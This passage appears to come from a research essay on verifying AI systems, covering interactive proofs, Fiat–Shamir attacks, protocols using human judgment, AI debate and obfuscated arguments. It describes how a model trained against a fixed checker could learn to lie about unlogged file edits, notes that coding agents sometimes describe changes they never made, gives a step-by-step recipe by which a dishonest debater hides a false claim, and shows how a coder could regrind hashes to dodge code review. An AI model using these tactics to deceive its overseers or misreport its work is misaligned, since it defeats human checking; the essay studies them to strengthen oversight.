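Interview experiments are less informative about practiced opponents. Hartwig's suspects each faced only one interview, and the liars overestimated their chances. Of the liars questioned by trained interviewers, 41.9% expected to pass as truthful, but 14.3% did. Practice would correct this misjudgment. Hartwig notes that human lie-catchers often get no feedback. Customs officers, for example, never find out about the smugglers they wave through. But when a model trains against a fixed judge, the model gets the feedback and can learn which denials succeed.

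Suppose a checker holds logs of a coding agent's test runs but not of its file edits. Training could teach the agent to be truthful about the tests and lie about the edits, even if nobody tells it which logs exist. If the checker instead logs everything and examines each action with 30% probability after the agent has answered, the agent has no pattern to learn. An agent that lies about five actions would then escape detection about 17% of the time.

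Honest models may also do worse than innocent people. The innocent students only had to describe a short errand they had just run. Gong and colleagues found that coding agents sometimes describe changes they never made. Checking against a log would reveal the false description whether or not the agent meant to deceive, so a mismatch is enough to reject the claim but not to conclude that the agent is dishonest.

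The legal rules depend less on a party's inexperience. New Hampshire knew what it had agreed to in the 1970s and was still held to it. Experience with the rules is more likely to change what a party commits to. A model that knows it will be held to its words has a reason to choose vague ones, as the dishonest debaters did in the OpenAI experiments. The expert-report rule partly addresses this by requiring experts to give their reasons along with their opinions, since a vague opinion is harder to maintain once the expert has shown the calculation behind it.

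## Asking questions the prover cannot predict: interactive proofs

An interviewer who holds back evidence has an advantage only while the suspect doesn't know what the evidence is. The verifier in a classical interactive proof needs no such secret. The prover may have unlimited computing power and know the claim, the rules and every question so far, but it doesn't know the next question, because the verifier draws it at random after receiving the previous answer. Theorists call a proof *public-coin* if the verifier sends only random draws, since it could toss its coins in front of the prover.

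### Sumcheck with a false total

*Sumcheck* lets a verifier check the sum of a very long list of numbers without adding them up, provided that the numbers are the values of a polynomial. Lund, Fortnow and colleagues (1992) introduced the algebraic technique behind it in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems*. A small example uses the polynomial

f(x, y, z) = x²y + y²z + z²x,

in which no variable has a power above 2. The claim concerns the sum of f over the eight ways of setting x, y and z to 0 or 1. All arithmetic takes place in a field of 101 elements, which here means the numbers 0 to 100, keeping only the remainder after division by 101. The true sum is 6, because f equals 1 when exactly two variables are 1, equals 3 when all three are, and is otherwise 0. A dishonest prover claims that the sum is 7.

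MIT's *SumCheck* (2026), a set of lecture notes, gives the procedure:

1. The prover leaves x open, adds up f over the four settings of y and z, and sends the result as a polynomial in x.
2. The verifier checks that this polynomial has no power above 2 and that its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to the claimed total.
3. The verifier draws a random number from 0 to 100 and fixes x at that number. The value of the prover's polynomial there becomes the new claimed total, for a sum over y and z only.
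4. They do the same for y and then for z. Once all three variables have values, the verifier computes f at that point and compares the result with the prover's last value.

The honest polynomial for the first round is 2x² + 2x + 1. Its values at 0 and 1 are 1 and 5, which add up to 6, so a prover who claims 7 cannot send it. The prover sends x² + 4x + 1 instead, with values 1 and 6. The verifier draws 5, where the prover's polynomial equals 46 and the honest one equals 61. The prover must now defend 46 as the new total, and it chooses its second polynomial knowing the draw.

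| Round | Honest polynomial | Prover sends | Total to match | Draw | Prover's value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2x² + 2x + 1 | x² + 4x + 1 | 7 | 5 | 46 | 61 |
| 2 | y² + 50y + 5 | 16y² + 20y + 5 | 46 | 3 | 7 | 63 |
| 3 | 5z² + 9z + 75 | 61z² + 99z + 75 | 7 | 4 | 33 | 90 |

The prover passes the check on its polynomial in every round but ends up committed to f(5, 3, 4) = 33. The verifier computes 75 + 36 + 80 = 191, which is 90 modulo 101, and rejects.

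No prover could have played this better. Each polynomial it sent agreed with the honest one at two values, 0 and 2. If the verifier had drawn either number, the false total would have become a true one, and the prover could have answered honestly from then on and won. The prover cannot arrange for more than two such values. The difference between its polynomial and the honest one is a nonzero polynomial with no power above 2, and such a polynomial equals zero at no more than two points. Each draw therefore rescues the prover with probability at most 2/101. Over three draws, the chance of accepting the false total is at most

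2/101 + 2/101 + 2/101 = 6/101, or about 5.9%.

This prover's exact chance is 1 − (99/101)³, or 5.8%.

The prover may use everything it has heard to decide which two numbers would let a false claim pass, but it must decide before the draw, and the draw doesn't depend on the conversation. The bound of 2/101 therefore holds no matter what was said earlier. In Zhang and colleagues' conference example, the organizer loses this protection by letting the model's answers guide what to check next.

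Three independent runs reduce the 6% error to about 0.02%, and a larger field can do the same in one run. The protocol saves the verifier more work as the number of variables grows. A sum over 40 variables has about 1.1 trillion terms, but the verifier reads only 40 short polynomials and computes f once. If f has degree 2 in each variable and the field's size is a 128-bit prime, the error is below one in a trillion trillion trillion.

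The proof is short, but researchers have made mistakes in similar ones. Garvía Bosshard, Bootle and Sprenger (2024) list several published proof systems with faulty analyses or descriptions, including one whose stated cheating probability was lower than the real one. In *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol*, they used the proof assistant Isabelle to check sumcheck's soundness. Their main theorem uses the polynomial's total degree, which is 3 here because of terms such as x²y, and so gives a bound of 9/101. They note that using the degree in each variable separately gives a tighter bound, here 6/101.

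Completeness is perfect, meaning that an honest prover with a true total always passes. This guarantee does not cover a prover who has the right total but makes a mistake in the argument. In an example from MIT, the total and the first polynomial are correct, but the prover sends a wrong second polynomial, and the verifier rejects at the last step.

### From sums to PSPACE

Sumcheck can also verify logical claims, because a polynomial can represent a logical formula. If a and b are 1 for true and 0 for false, "a and b" becomes ab, and "not a" becomes 1 − a. The polynomial for a formula equals 1 where the formula is true and 0 where it is false, so its sum over all settings counts the solutions. A prover can therefore use sumcheck to convince a verifier that a formula has no solutions, even though nobody knows a general way to prove this with a short written proof.

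Lund and colleagues used this technique to give an interactive proof for every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, a family of classes that starts with P and NP and lies within PSPACE. Adi Shamir then extended the method to all of PSPACE. Researchers already knew that every problem with a single-prover interactive proof lies in PSPACE, so IP, the class of such problems, equals PSPACE. With two separated provers, as in the cross-examination of copies, the class of provable problems grows to NEXP.

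Shamir's prover may need exponentially more time than the original computation. In 2008, Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum published a protocol, now known as GKR, that avoids this slowdown for computations that split into a modest number of parallel layers. It applies sumcheck to one layer after another. The prover's work is polynomial in the size of the computation, and the verifier's work grows roughly with the length of the input plus the number of layers. Theorists call such a proof *doubly efficient*. An AI developer would need a protocol like this, since a real model cannot take exponential time to prove its answers.

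### Challenges that the prover can compute

Interactive proofs are inconvenient when thousands of computers must check the same proof, as on a blockchain. The *Fiat–Shamir transform*, proposed by Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir, replaces the verifier's random draws with a *hash function*, a fixed public procedure that turns any text into a number that looks random. The prover hashes the proof so far, uses the result as the next challenge, and publishes the finished proof for anyone to check.

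The prover can now see the challenge before it decides what to send. If the challenge would expose a false claim, the prover can discard the message and try another. In the sumcheck example, it would need about 50 attempts on average to find a first polynomial whose hash is one of the two values that let it escape detection. A 128-bit field makes this search infeasible, but the guarantee now covers only provers with limited computing power, whereas sumcheck with a live verifier is sound against any prover.

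A worse failure, called *weak Fiat–Shamir*, occurs if the hash leaves out the statement under proof. Suppose that the prover hashes only its own polynomials and gets the challenges 5, 3 and 4, as in the table. Its last value is 33, but f(5, 3, 4) is 90. Because f was not hashed, the prover can change it after seeing the challenges without altering them, so it never has to guess them. It adds 44 to f, and f + 44 equals 134 at that point, which is 33 modulo 101. Every check now passes, and the published proof appears to show that f + 44 has a sum of 7, although its true sum is 55.

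This mistake is common. Dao, Miller and colleagues (2023) surveyed open-source code and found 36 weak implementations affecting 12 proof systems. In one private blockchain protocol, the flaw could have let an attacker create unlimited currency. Leaving other parts of the proof out of the hash can be just as damaging. Solana Foundation's *Post Mortem* (2025) describes a program for confidential transfers that failed to hash some components, which could have let an attacker forge a proof and mint unlimited tokens. Auditors had already examined the program. Engineers patched the flaw within days of a researcher's report in April 2025, and the foundation knew of no attack that used it. Two months later, the Solana Foundation (2025) disclosed another omitted component in the same program.

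Hashing the whole statement fixes weak Fiat–Shamir, but in 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed that this is not always enough. As *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) summarizes their result, for every hash function a circuit can be designed for which the hashed version of a GKR-based proof accepts a false statement. The statement in GKR describes a computation, which can include the hash function itself. The computation can therefore calculate the challenge that the hash will produce and supply values that look right at exactly that point. This attack fails against a verifier who tosses coins, because no circuit can compute the result of a future toss. The 2026 paper's machine-checked bounds therefore apply only to the interactive protocol with truly random challenges.

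Fenzi (2026) extends the attack in *How to prove more false statements* to systems that run a program to generate the statement. If the first challenge depends on the program rather than the statement it generates, a cheating prover may be able to prepare an acceptable proof before the statement is fixed. Fenzi proves that deriving the first challenge from the generated statement restores the soundness of the underlying protocol.

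Opinions differ on how much this matters in practice. Fenzi stresses that the 2025 attack applies to natural protocols already in use. The security researcher Schneier (2025), in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, considers the situations where it works still highly contrived, but thinks the result rules out any general proof that Fiat–Shamir is secure. These views are compatible because the attack defeats ordinary protocols using unusual circuits. An ordinary user has no reason to write such a circuit, but an AI system that writes both a program and the proof of its output could write one.

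Code review can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a team uses a hash of each pull request to select 10 of its 20 files for close reading. A coder that has hidden a fault in one file can reword a comment and recompute the hash until the selection misses that file, which takes two attempts on average. The team can prevent this by drawing the files at random after submission, as long as the coder cannot withdraw the request and resubmit it.

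### Human judgment has no formula

Sumcheck ends with the verifier computing f(5, 3, 4), although the original claim concerned only zeros and ones. The verifier can do this because it has a formula for f. If f were instead a person's opinion of a contract, given three yes-or-no facts about it, the verifier could not ask what the person would think if the first fact were 5. GKR can't be applied to human judgment either, because it needs the code of a computation to turn each step into algebra, and human judgment has no such code.

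Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) address this problem in *How to Avoid Debate*. Like theorists of debate, they represent human judgment as an *oracle*, a black box that a computation can consult. A proof method *relativizes* if it still works when the computation has access to any oracle. The usual proof that IP equals PSPACE does not relativize, so earlier researchers turned to competing provers. But debate relies on two equally able models, at least one of them truthful, and Chen and colleagues doubt that developers can count on this.

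A single prover cannot handle every computation with an oracle. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 proof of this by Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan. Suppose a contract has 1,000 clauses and is acceptable only if a lawyer would approve every one. If one clause is bad and the prover says otherwise, ten random checks find it only 1% of the time. When the result depends on every answer, the verifier has to check nearly all of them. Chen and colleagues therefore look for computations where a few checks are enough, and find two kinds.

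### Computations that tolerate wrong answers

The first kind is *robust*. A computation is ε-robust if changing up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers never changes the result. For example, if a 1%-robust computation asks a human 100,000 questions, any 1,000 of the answers could be wrong without affecting the result. The definition also covers computations in which a wrong answer changes which questions come later.

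The simplest protocol for this case combines a commitment with random checks:

1. The prover carries out the whole computation and writes down every question for the human, with the answer.
2. It sends the verifier a short hash of the list. The hash works as a commitment, because the prover can later reveal any single entry and show that it was on the list, but it cannot feasibly find a second version of that entry that also fits.
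3. The prover shows, with a cryptographic method that Joe Kilian published in 1992, that it knows a list that fits the hash and that the computation gives the claimed result if the answers on the list are right. No human takes part in this step.
4. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random. The prover reveals them, and the verifier puts those questions to the human. A single wrong answer means rejection.

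If at most a fraction ε of the listed answers are wrong, robustness guarantees that the result is still right. If more are wrong, 2/ε random checks miss all of them with probability at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), which is below 14%. For ε = 1%, the human answers 200 questions, whether the computation contains 10,000 judgments or ten million. About 460 questions would bring the chance of missing every error below 1%.

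As in sumcheck, the prover commits before it learns which entries matter. Reversing steps 2 and 4 would break the protocol, because the prover could answer the chosen questions correctly and lie about the rest.

This version is secure only against provers that cannot break the hash. Chen and colleagues also give versions that hold against provers with unlimited computing power, but they had to repair their first idea because it left the prover room to revise. When later questions depend on earlier answers, many slightly different lists may be consistent with what the prover has already said. The prover could wait to see which entries the verifier requests, then pick a list to suit them. To prevent this, the prover first sends a checksum for each level of questions. No two lists close to the correct one have the same checksum, so the prover can no longer switch between them. The number of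 questions the human must answer grows with the number of levels; with ten levels, the human answers at least ten times as many.

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement because people make mistakes, so a result that depends on a handful of human answers doesn't mean much. They also suggest that redundancy, such as asking several people and taking the majority answer, could make many tasks robust.

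Redundancy does not help with the contract. Majority votes protect against scattered mistakes, but a dishonest prover can put all its false answers on one clause. Suppose five lawyers judge each of the 1,000 clauses and the majority decides. Three wrong answers on one clause can still reverse the verdict, so the computation tolerates only two wrong answers out of 5,000. At that level, 2/ε is 5,000, which means checking every answer. Adding more lawyers never raises the tolerable share above 0.05%, so the protocol would still need at least 4,000 checks, whereas one lawyer could read the whole contract by checking 1,000 clauses.

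The protocol therefore suits claims that depend on an overall pattern, such as a clear majority of readers preferring one draft to another. It works poorly for claims that no fault exists anywhere, which include many safety claims about code or contracts. Li and colleagues prove that any protocol that treats human judgment as a black box must have some limitation of this sort.

An honest prover may also have trouble with step 4. In the theory, the prover can consult the same oracle as the verifier, so its list is always correct. An AI system would more likely have to predict what a person would say. A model that predicts wrongly 1% of the time would pass all 200 checks only 13% of the time, which is very poor completeness. Allowing a few mismatches would help if the computation tolerates more errors than an honest model makes. If the computation is 5% robust, for example, the verifier could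 ask 200 questions and accept up to five mismatches. An honest model with a 1% error rate would then pass 98% of the time, while a list with more than 5% wrong answers would pass about 6% of the time.

Like the earlier theory of debate, the protocol counts the human's answers as correct by definition. If a prover has learned which questions people answer wrongly, the protocol will accept those wrong answers as true.

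### Oracles with algebraic structure

The second kind of computation need not be robust, but its oracle must be a low-degree polynomial. The prover commits to two polynomials, one encoding all the questions to the oracle and the other encoding all the answers. The verifier picks a random point, and the prover reveals the values of both polynomials there. The verifier then queries the oracle at the first value and checks the result against the second. One query is enough, as in sumcheck, because if any encoded answer is wrong, the two sides of the comparison are different low-degree polynomials, which agree at very few points.

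This removes the problem of a single bad clause, since one false entry changes the polynomial almost everywhere. But the verifier asks about a random point in a large field, which usually corresponds to no real question, so a person could not answer. A database is a better candidate because a standard method extends any table of values to a polynomial. Chen and colleagues mention the web as an example. The theory counts a query to that polynomial as a single step, but with an ordinary database, the value at a random point usually depends on every entry, so someone the verifier trusts would have to compute it. Chen and colleagues see the result as a first step toward oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn, which might one day include some kinds of human judgment.

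Both protocols still require a written description of the computation, including which questions to ask the human and how to combine the answers. A developer could write one for a checklist applied to every clause of a contract. Writing one for judging whether a research project was sound is much harder, and developers want AI systems partly for tasks that nobody knows how to specify. Chen and colleagues list this as an open problem. They have not yet run experiments, and they leave open which realistic oversight tasks are robust enough for their method.

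## Letting a rival choose the questions: debate and obfuscated arguments

Ten random checks of a 1,000-clause contract will probably miss a single bad clause, but a rival who knows where it is can direct the verifier to it. Irving and colleagues based their 2018 debate proposal on this idea. The rival can be a copy of the same model, so the two sides are about equally able.

The judge's verdict is the only reward in training, and the game is *zero-sum*, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both seemed honest, but they could then earn the reward by telling lies that fit together. Nobody tells either debater to lie, and both may give the same answer. The hope is that training teaches them that false answers lose. After training, users can take the model's answer without running a debate.

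### One path through a large argument

Irving and colleagues illustrate the method with counting primes. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She must split the range in half and give a count for each half. Her opponent, Bob, picks a half whose count is wrong, and she splits that half in turn.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits it | Bob disputes |
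|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 0 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5 and rules against Alice. At each split, her two counts must add up to the disputed total, so if the total is false, at least one of the counts is false and Bob can pick it. The judge checks four additions and one number. Thirty splits would be enough for all the numbers up to about a billion.

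The full argument for a count is a tree that branches at every split, and the judge follows a single path through it. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. A novice can't tell whether a professional's opening move is good, but can count the score after two professionals have played the game out. In both cases, the path is informative only if the players chose it well. Beth Barnes similarly told Filan (2021) that a debate transcript should convince a judge only on the assumption that the unchallenged statements were correct.

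The proof that debate reaches PSPACE uses the same idea. Every PSPACE problem can be written as a game in which Alice and Bob take turns for a polynomial number of moves, and a fast test H then determines the winner. If the answer to the problem is yes, Alice can win whatever Bob plays, and if it is no, Bob can win whatever Alice plays. Working out who should win may mean exploring exponentially many sequences of moves, but the judge only has to run H on the sequence that was played.

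The judge does not need to read all of that sequence. *Debate is efficient with your time* extends its logarithmic bound on how much the judge must read to every yes-or-no function that debate can efficiently decide, again assuming all-powerful debaters.

Irving and colleagues tested a small version of debate with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that saw only six pixels of each image. An honest player and a liar took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, and neither could misreport a pixel. When the pixels were chosen at random instead, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. The honest player won 88.9% of debates when the liar had to name a false digit at the start, but only 74.4% when the liar could win with any wrong digit and so could change the lie during the game. The gap was wider with four pixels, where the honest player won 85.2% of debates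 in the first case and 59.7% in the second.

This test shows the value of commitment, but it made good replies easy to find. A game lasted at most six moves, and both players chose each move by simulating thousands of continuations against the actual judge.

### When neither side can find the error

Bob could beat Alice on the primes up to 16 because he knew the true count for every range. For numbers of up to n bits, the fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite takes about 2^(n/2) steps. With 200-bit numbers, the judge would still need only 200 splits and one check, while Bob would need about 10³⁰ steps to know which half to dispute. The PSPACE proof doesn't count these steps because it assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

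Alice can lie without knowing the true counts. Barnes and colleagues consider debaters who know the total for a large range but can only estimate the counts within it. Alice overstates the total by eight. At each split, she starts from her best estimates and spreads the excess evenly over the two halves, so neither half looks worse than the other. Bob knows the total is wrong but has to guess where the errors are. If the excess ends up as eight wrong counts among about a million small ranges, a path of 20 guesses reaches one of them about once in 131,000 debates.

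This is an obfuscated argument. As Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the problem, the dishonest debater's strategy takes little computation, but the honest debater must solve an intractable problem to win.

The standard example, from Barnes and Christiano, uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Fast tests can show that such a number is not prime without revealing its factors. Finding the factors is far harder, and the example assumes that neither debater can do it.

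1. The dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factors other than itself.
2. To support this, it picks a number X and makes two claims: there is no factor below X, and there is no factor above X. It chooses X so that, as far as either debater can tell, a factor is equally likely to lie on either side.
3. The honest debater knows from the primality test that at least one of these claims is false. It doesn't know which, so it guesses.
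4. The dishonest debater splits the disputed interval in the same way, and the debate continues.

After 20 rounds there are about a million possible intervals, and at most two of them contain a factor. The honest debater therefore has at best about one chance in 500,000 of reaching a false claim. It could do better only by knowing which half to dispute. But a debater who always knew that could keep halving the interval until only a factor was left, which would take at most 2,048 steps. Winning reliably is therefore as hard as factoring the number.

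Siding with whoever has an argument that nobody can fault wouldn't settle the debate, because the honest debater has an argument too: the primality test and a proof that it works. The dishonest debater can reply that the proof contains an error it can't locate, which is what the honest debater says about the intervals. Checking individual steps is unlikely to help the judge, since every step in the honest argument is correct and so is almost every step in the dishonest one.

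Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat a real debate. The honest debater could explain that an error in a short proof is much easier to find than a factor of a 617-digit number, so failing to find an error is stronger evidence that none exists. The problem becomes serious if a dishonest debater can build arguments that don't differ so obviously from honest ones.

### A recipe for any false claim

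In formal logic, the construction works for every false claim. Call the claim F. The dishonest debater picks another statement, A, that neither side can settle and that seems as likely to be true as false. It then asserts

- A, and
- A ⇒ F (if A is true, then F is true).

Together these prove F. Since F is false, exactly one of them must be false. If A is false, the error is in the first, and if A is true, it is in the second.

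To defend A, the debater picks a new unsettled statement, B, and asserts "B ⇒ A" and "(B ⇒ A) ⇒ A". To defend A ⇒ F, it does the same with a statement C. An implication is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so the four resulting claims contain exactly one error:

| If A is | and | the only false claim is |
|---|---|---|
| false | B is true | B ⇒ A |
| false | B is false | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |
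| true | C is true | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| true | C is false | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |

The debater can repeat this step as often as it likes. Splitting a true claim produces two true claims, and splitting a false one produces one true claim and one false claim. After 10 rounds of splitting, exactly one of the 1,024 final claims is false, so checking one at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding it. Suppose a judge thinks that an argument is equally likely to be sound or to be one of these constructions. If the judge checks one claim at random and finds it true, the chance that the argument is a construction falls only from 50% to 49.98%.

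The construction takes very little work. A debate follows one path, so at depth 10 the dishonest debater needs ten unsettled statements and never has to find out whether any of them is true. The honest debater would have to settle all ten to be sure of reaching the error.

Barnes and Christiano give a looser version for ordinary language. The dishonest debater looks for a subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if its answer is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support the answer if the judge accepts it. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to make its answer easy to defend.

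### What happened with human debaters

Barnes ran into the problem while playing both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes. She was confident that, without friction, the water would squirt equally far from both, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she used Bernoulli's principle, which links faster flow to lower pressure, to argue that one pipe would squirt farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this was wrong but could not find the mistake. She could have asked the judge to weigh the perpetual motion argument against the Bernoulli argument as a whole, but debate is meant to spare the judge such comparisons by narrowing the dispute to one small claim.

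OpenAI's team kept running physics debates in 2020. Judges from an online recruiting platform were often inattentive or reasoned poorly, so the researchers added a screening test. They accepted people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly but got at least one easy physics question wrong. This gave them careful judges who still found the physics hard.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a dishonest debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying. They published three examples as trees, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each point in a tree is a question with an honest and a dishonest answer, and the answers below each point are supposed to support the answer at that point. Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find the flaw without examining every point.

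The researchers also drew two partial trees for honest arguments. Each had about 30 points and was less than half filled in. At the end points, the largest disagreement was between a probability of about 100% and one of 96%. To favor the honest side, a judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident about a small physics claim, which the researchers thought was probably too much to expect.

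Theorists already knew that optimal play could be computationally intractable. Barnes and Christiano's new claim was that people could often create such situations in ordinary language. Their evidence for this is thin. When a reader asked whether they had shown the arguments to other experts, Barnes replied that they had not systematically. She later told Filan that the team had written a number of these arguments and "eyeballed them", but had not robustly shown by experiment that the strategy works. They also published no figures for how often it made judges choose the wrong answer. The trees therefore show only that a few people who knew the physics could not see an easy way to locate the errors. But people may be poor at this strategy, and a model trained to win debates could become better at it.

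Researchers have nevertheless treated obfuscated arguments as a central problem. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines how a developer might argue that a system trained by debate is safe, names them as the main reason a debate might reach a different result from the full argument. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists ways to avoid them as a subject of active research.

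### Judging every step instead

If nobody can pick out the bad step, a judge could try to examine every step. This is too much work for one person, but many people could each take one. William Saunders and colleagues at the research organization Ought (2020) tested this method, which they call *factored evaluation*, on arguments about film reviews.

An expert read a review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and the subclaims with quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations that counted against each step. Each judge saw one step without the rest of the argument and estimated how likely it was to be valid. At least four people judged each step, and the method accepted a claim only if every step passed. The main analysis covered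 49 arguments and 2,722 judgments.

| What judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Subclaims and quotations, one step at a time | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

These figures overstate how well the method works, because Ought chose the passing marks afterward, separately for each row, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping precision above 80%. With a different rule for combining the judgments, accuracy for the full arguments fell to 59%, and only 60% of the accepted claims were true. Ought describes the method as brittle because judges disagreed widely about the same step. The results also do not establish that adding subclaims was better than showing quotations alone.

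False claims mostly got through because judges overlooked missing evidence. In one argument, a reviewer was glad that a film was spreading despite a ban in China. The claim said the reviewer was glad that the film's *political statement* was spreading, but the reviewer was excited about its artistic treatment of history. None of the subclaims supported the detail about politics. The second expert could not point this out because the rules allowed only quotations, and a quotation cannot show that evidence is missing. A person could have identified this flaw, so the argument was not obfuscated. Letting the second expert write objections might have fixed the problem.

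Even with better objections, judging every step would work badly for long arguments. The arguments with subclaims averaged 4.2 steps. If judges accept each sound step 90% of the time, independently, an honest argument of that length passes about 64% of the time, but one with 30 steps passes only 4% of the time. For the longer argument to pass 90% of the time, judges would have to accept 99.65% of its sound steps. Debate was meant to avoid this by asking the judge about one well-chosen step. Against an obfuscated argument, the choice is no better than random, so checking one step gives almost no soundness, while checking every step with fallible judges gives poor completeness.

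### Can the honest debater expose the tactic?

A natural reply is to let the honest debater argue that the other side's argument is suspicious. When a reader suggested this, Barnes agreed that it was the obvious next step, but she expected the reasons for suspicion to be hard to defend. A physicist may feel that an argument about forces is needlessly messy and that one about energy would be cleaner. This feeling comes from having solved many problems, so a judge who has solved none can't check it. An obfuscated argument can therefore succeed by looking normal to the judge, even if the other expert finds it suspicious.

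Barnes and Christiano considered two possible signs of an obfuscated argument, but honest arguments can show both. The first is that the argument is long and depends on every step. The second is that it differs from the reasons that led the debater to its answer. This happens with honest debaters too, because they may have reached their answer through shortcuts that a layperson would not accept, and must build a longer argument for the judge.

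*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 follow-up to the work on doubly-efficient debate, explores a more precise test. In the RSA example, Bob could choose two large primes, multiply them, and ask a fresh copy of Alice about the factors of the product. Bob already knows the factors, so if the copy wrongly says that an interval contains none, he can move the debate to his own number and prove the copy wrong. This would show that Alice claims to know things about factors that she doesn't know.

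The test works only if Bob can make problems that have known answers and look just like the ones in the debate. He can't do this for some problems, such as *proof-of-work* puzzles, where the solver must find an input that a hash function turns into a rare kind of output, such as one that starts with many zeros. Bob can't start from a solution, because finding one is the hard part. A reader also asked what would happen if the copy said "I don't know". The reply was that Bob would then have to show that his problem and the original were about equally hard, and that nobody on the project knew a useful way to define equal hardness.

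More computing time would help the honest debater in milder cases. If the question is which of many designs is best, for example, a little more searching may turn up a better one and settle the debate. But with factoring, the gap between finding nothing and finding a factor is enormous, so a little more time makes almost no difference.

### What bounded debaters can establish

Another reader of Barnes and Christiano's post proposed that both debaters write out their whole arguments in advance, in terms the judge can understand. The honest debater could then look for a contradiction or an unsupported sentence and quote it. Barnes replied that this works and is close to how she expected people to run debates in practice, but that it limits how long an argument can be.

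Debaters that run in polynomial time can write out and search only arguments of polynomial length. Alice could hand over the whole text of such an argument, and a model trained to imitate the judge could check every step. This is why a judge can trust only conclusions in MA when the debaters run in polynomial time. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debate could also find one error in a far larger argument tree that nobody writes down.

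The follow-up from 2024 shows how debate can lose the advantage of not having to write out the whole tree. Suppose an AI reaches an answer in 1,000 steps using shortcuts, and explaining each shortcut to a human takes another 1,000 steps, so the full explanation has a million steps. If Bob can point to the one bad shortcut, Alice has to explain only that one, and the debate needs about 2,000 steps. If neither knows which shortcut is bad, Bob must go through all 1,000 explanations, and the total is a million again.

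Barnes and Christiano think that this excludes much of what experts know. A specialist may be right to have 90% confidence in an answer without being able to write, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check at every step. AI models may have the same difficulty with patterns learned from data. A model could defend a rule of thumb by claiming that the rule worked on each half of its training examples, and invite its opponent to dispute one half. But neither debater is likely to remember how the rule performed on each example, so the opponent can only guess which half to dispute.

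The limit still allows debate to work for robust arguments, where random checks are enough. For other arguments, the debaters must be able to search the whole text. Debate can still save the judge a great deal of work, since a model may be able to search all of an argument that is far too long for a person to read.

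## Requiring the whole argument in writing

In an obfuscated argument, the dishonest debater never writes out most of what it relies on. For example, it may assert that a number has no factor below X, which nobody can check in a reasonable time. In 2023, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed *doubly-efficient debate*, in which the prover must write out the whole argument, in steps that a person could judge, before the rival responds. The honest side needs little more computing time than the task itself takes, and the judge needs far less.

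Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a task as a list of instructions, some of which call for human judgment. In their example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions are to search for studies, keep only randomized trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks, drop any study with a clear methodological flaw, and combine the rest statistically. Combining the results is mechanical, but deciding whether a flaw is clear takes judgment.

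The simplest version assumes that each question for a human has one fixed answer:

1. The prover carries out the instructions and writes down the result of every step, including its prediction of how a human would answer each question of judgment.
2. The rival names one step that it says is wrong.
3. The judge reads that step and the earlier results it depends on. If the step calls for judgment, a human answers that one question. The prover wins if the step is right and loses if it is wrong.

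The rival can find a wrong step by carrying out the instructions itself and comparing the two records. If the prover's final answer is false, the records must differ somewhere. All results before the first difference are correct, so the prover's entry at that point must be wrong. For a task of T steps, the comparison takes time roughly proportional to T log T, even if the prover has unlimited computing power. An honest prover's record contains no wrong step, so the honest side always wins.

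The prover must finish its written argument before it hears the objection, so it cannot revise the argument in response. It also cannot obfuscate, because "there is no factor below X" is not an acceptable step. It would have to write out a search through all the numbers below X, which neither side could finish.

Writing an argument down fixes its words but not their meaning. The theory assumes every step has a definite answer, so in practice someone would have to exclude ambiguous phrases like "handles all dates".

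### Finding the wrong step

When a step calls for judgment, the rival can tell that it is wrong only by predicting what a human would say. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) gives some evidence of how well language models find errors in written arguments. In a set of 21 mathematical proofs, models that read each proof as a whole caught eight of the ten flawed ones. They missed proofs that presented false mathematical claims, unfamiliar to the model, in a rigorous-looking form. An agent that checked every step and traced the outside facts behind it rejected all ten. The agent went wrong where its underlying model didn't know a specialist convention. The success rates may not carry over to other material, because the set was small and the researchers chose difficult proofs.

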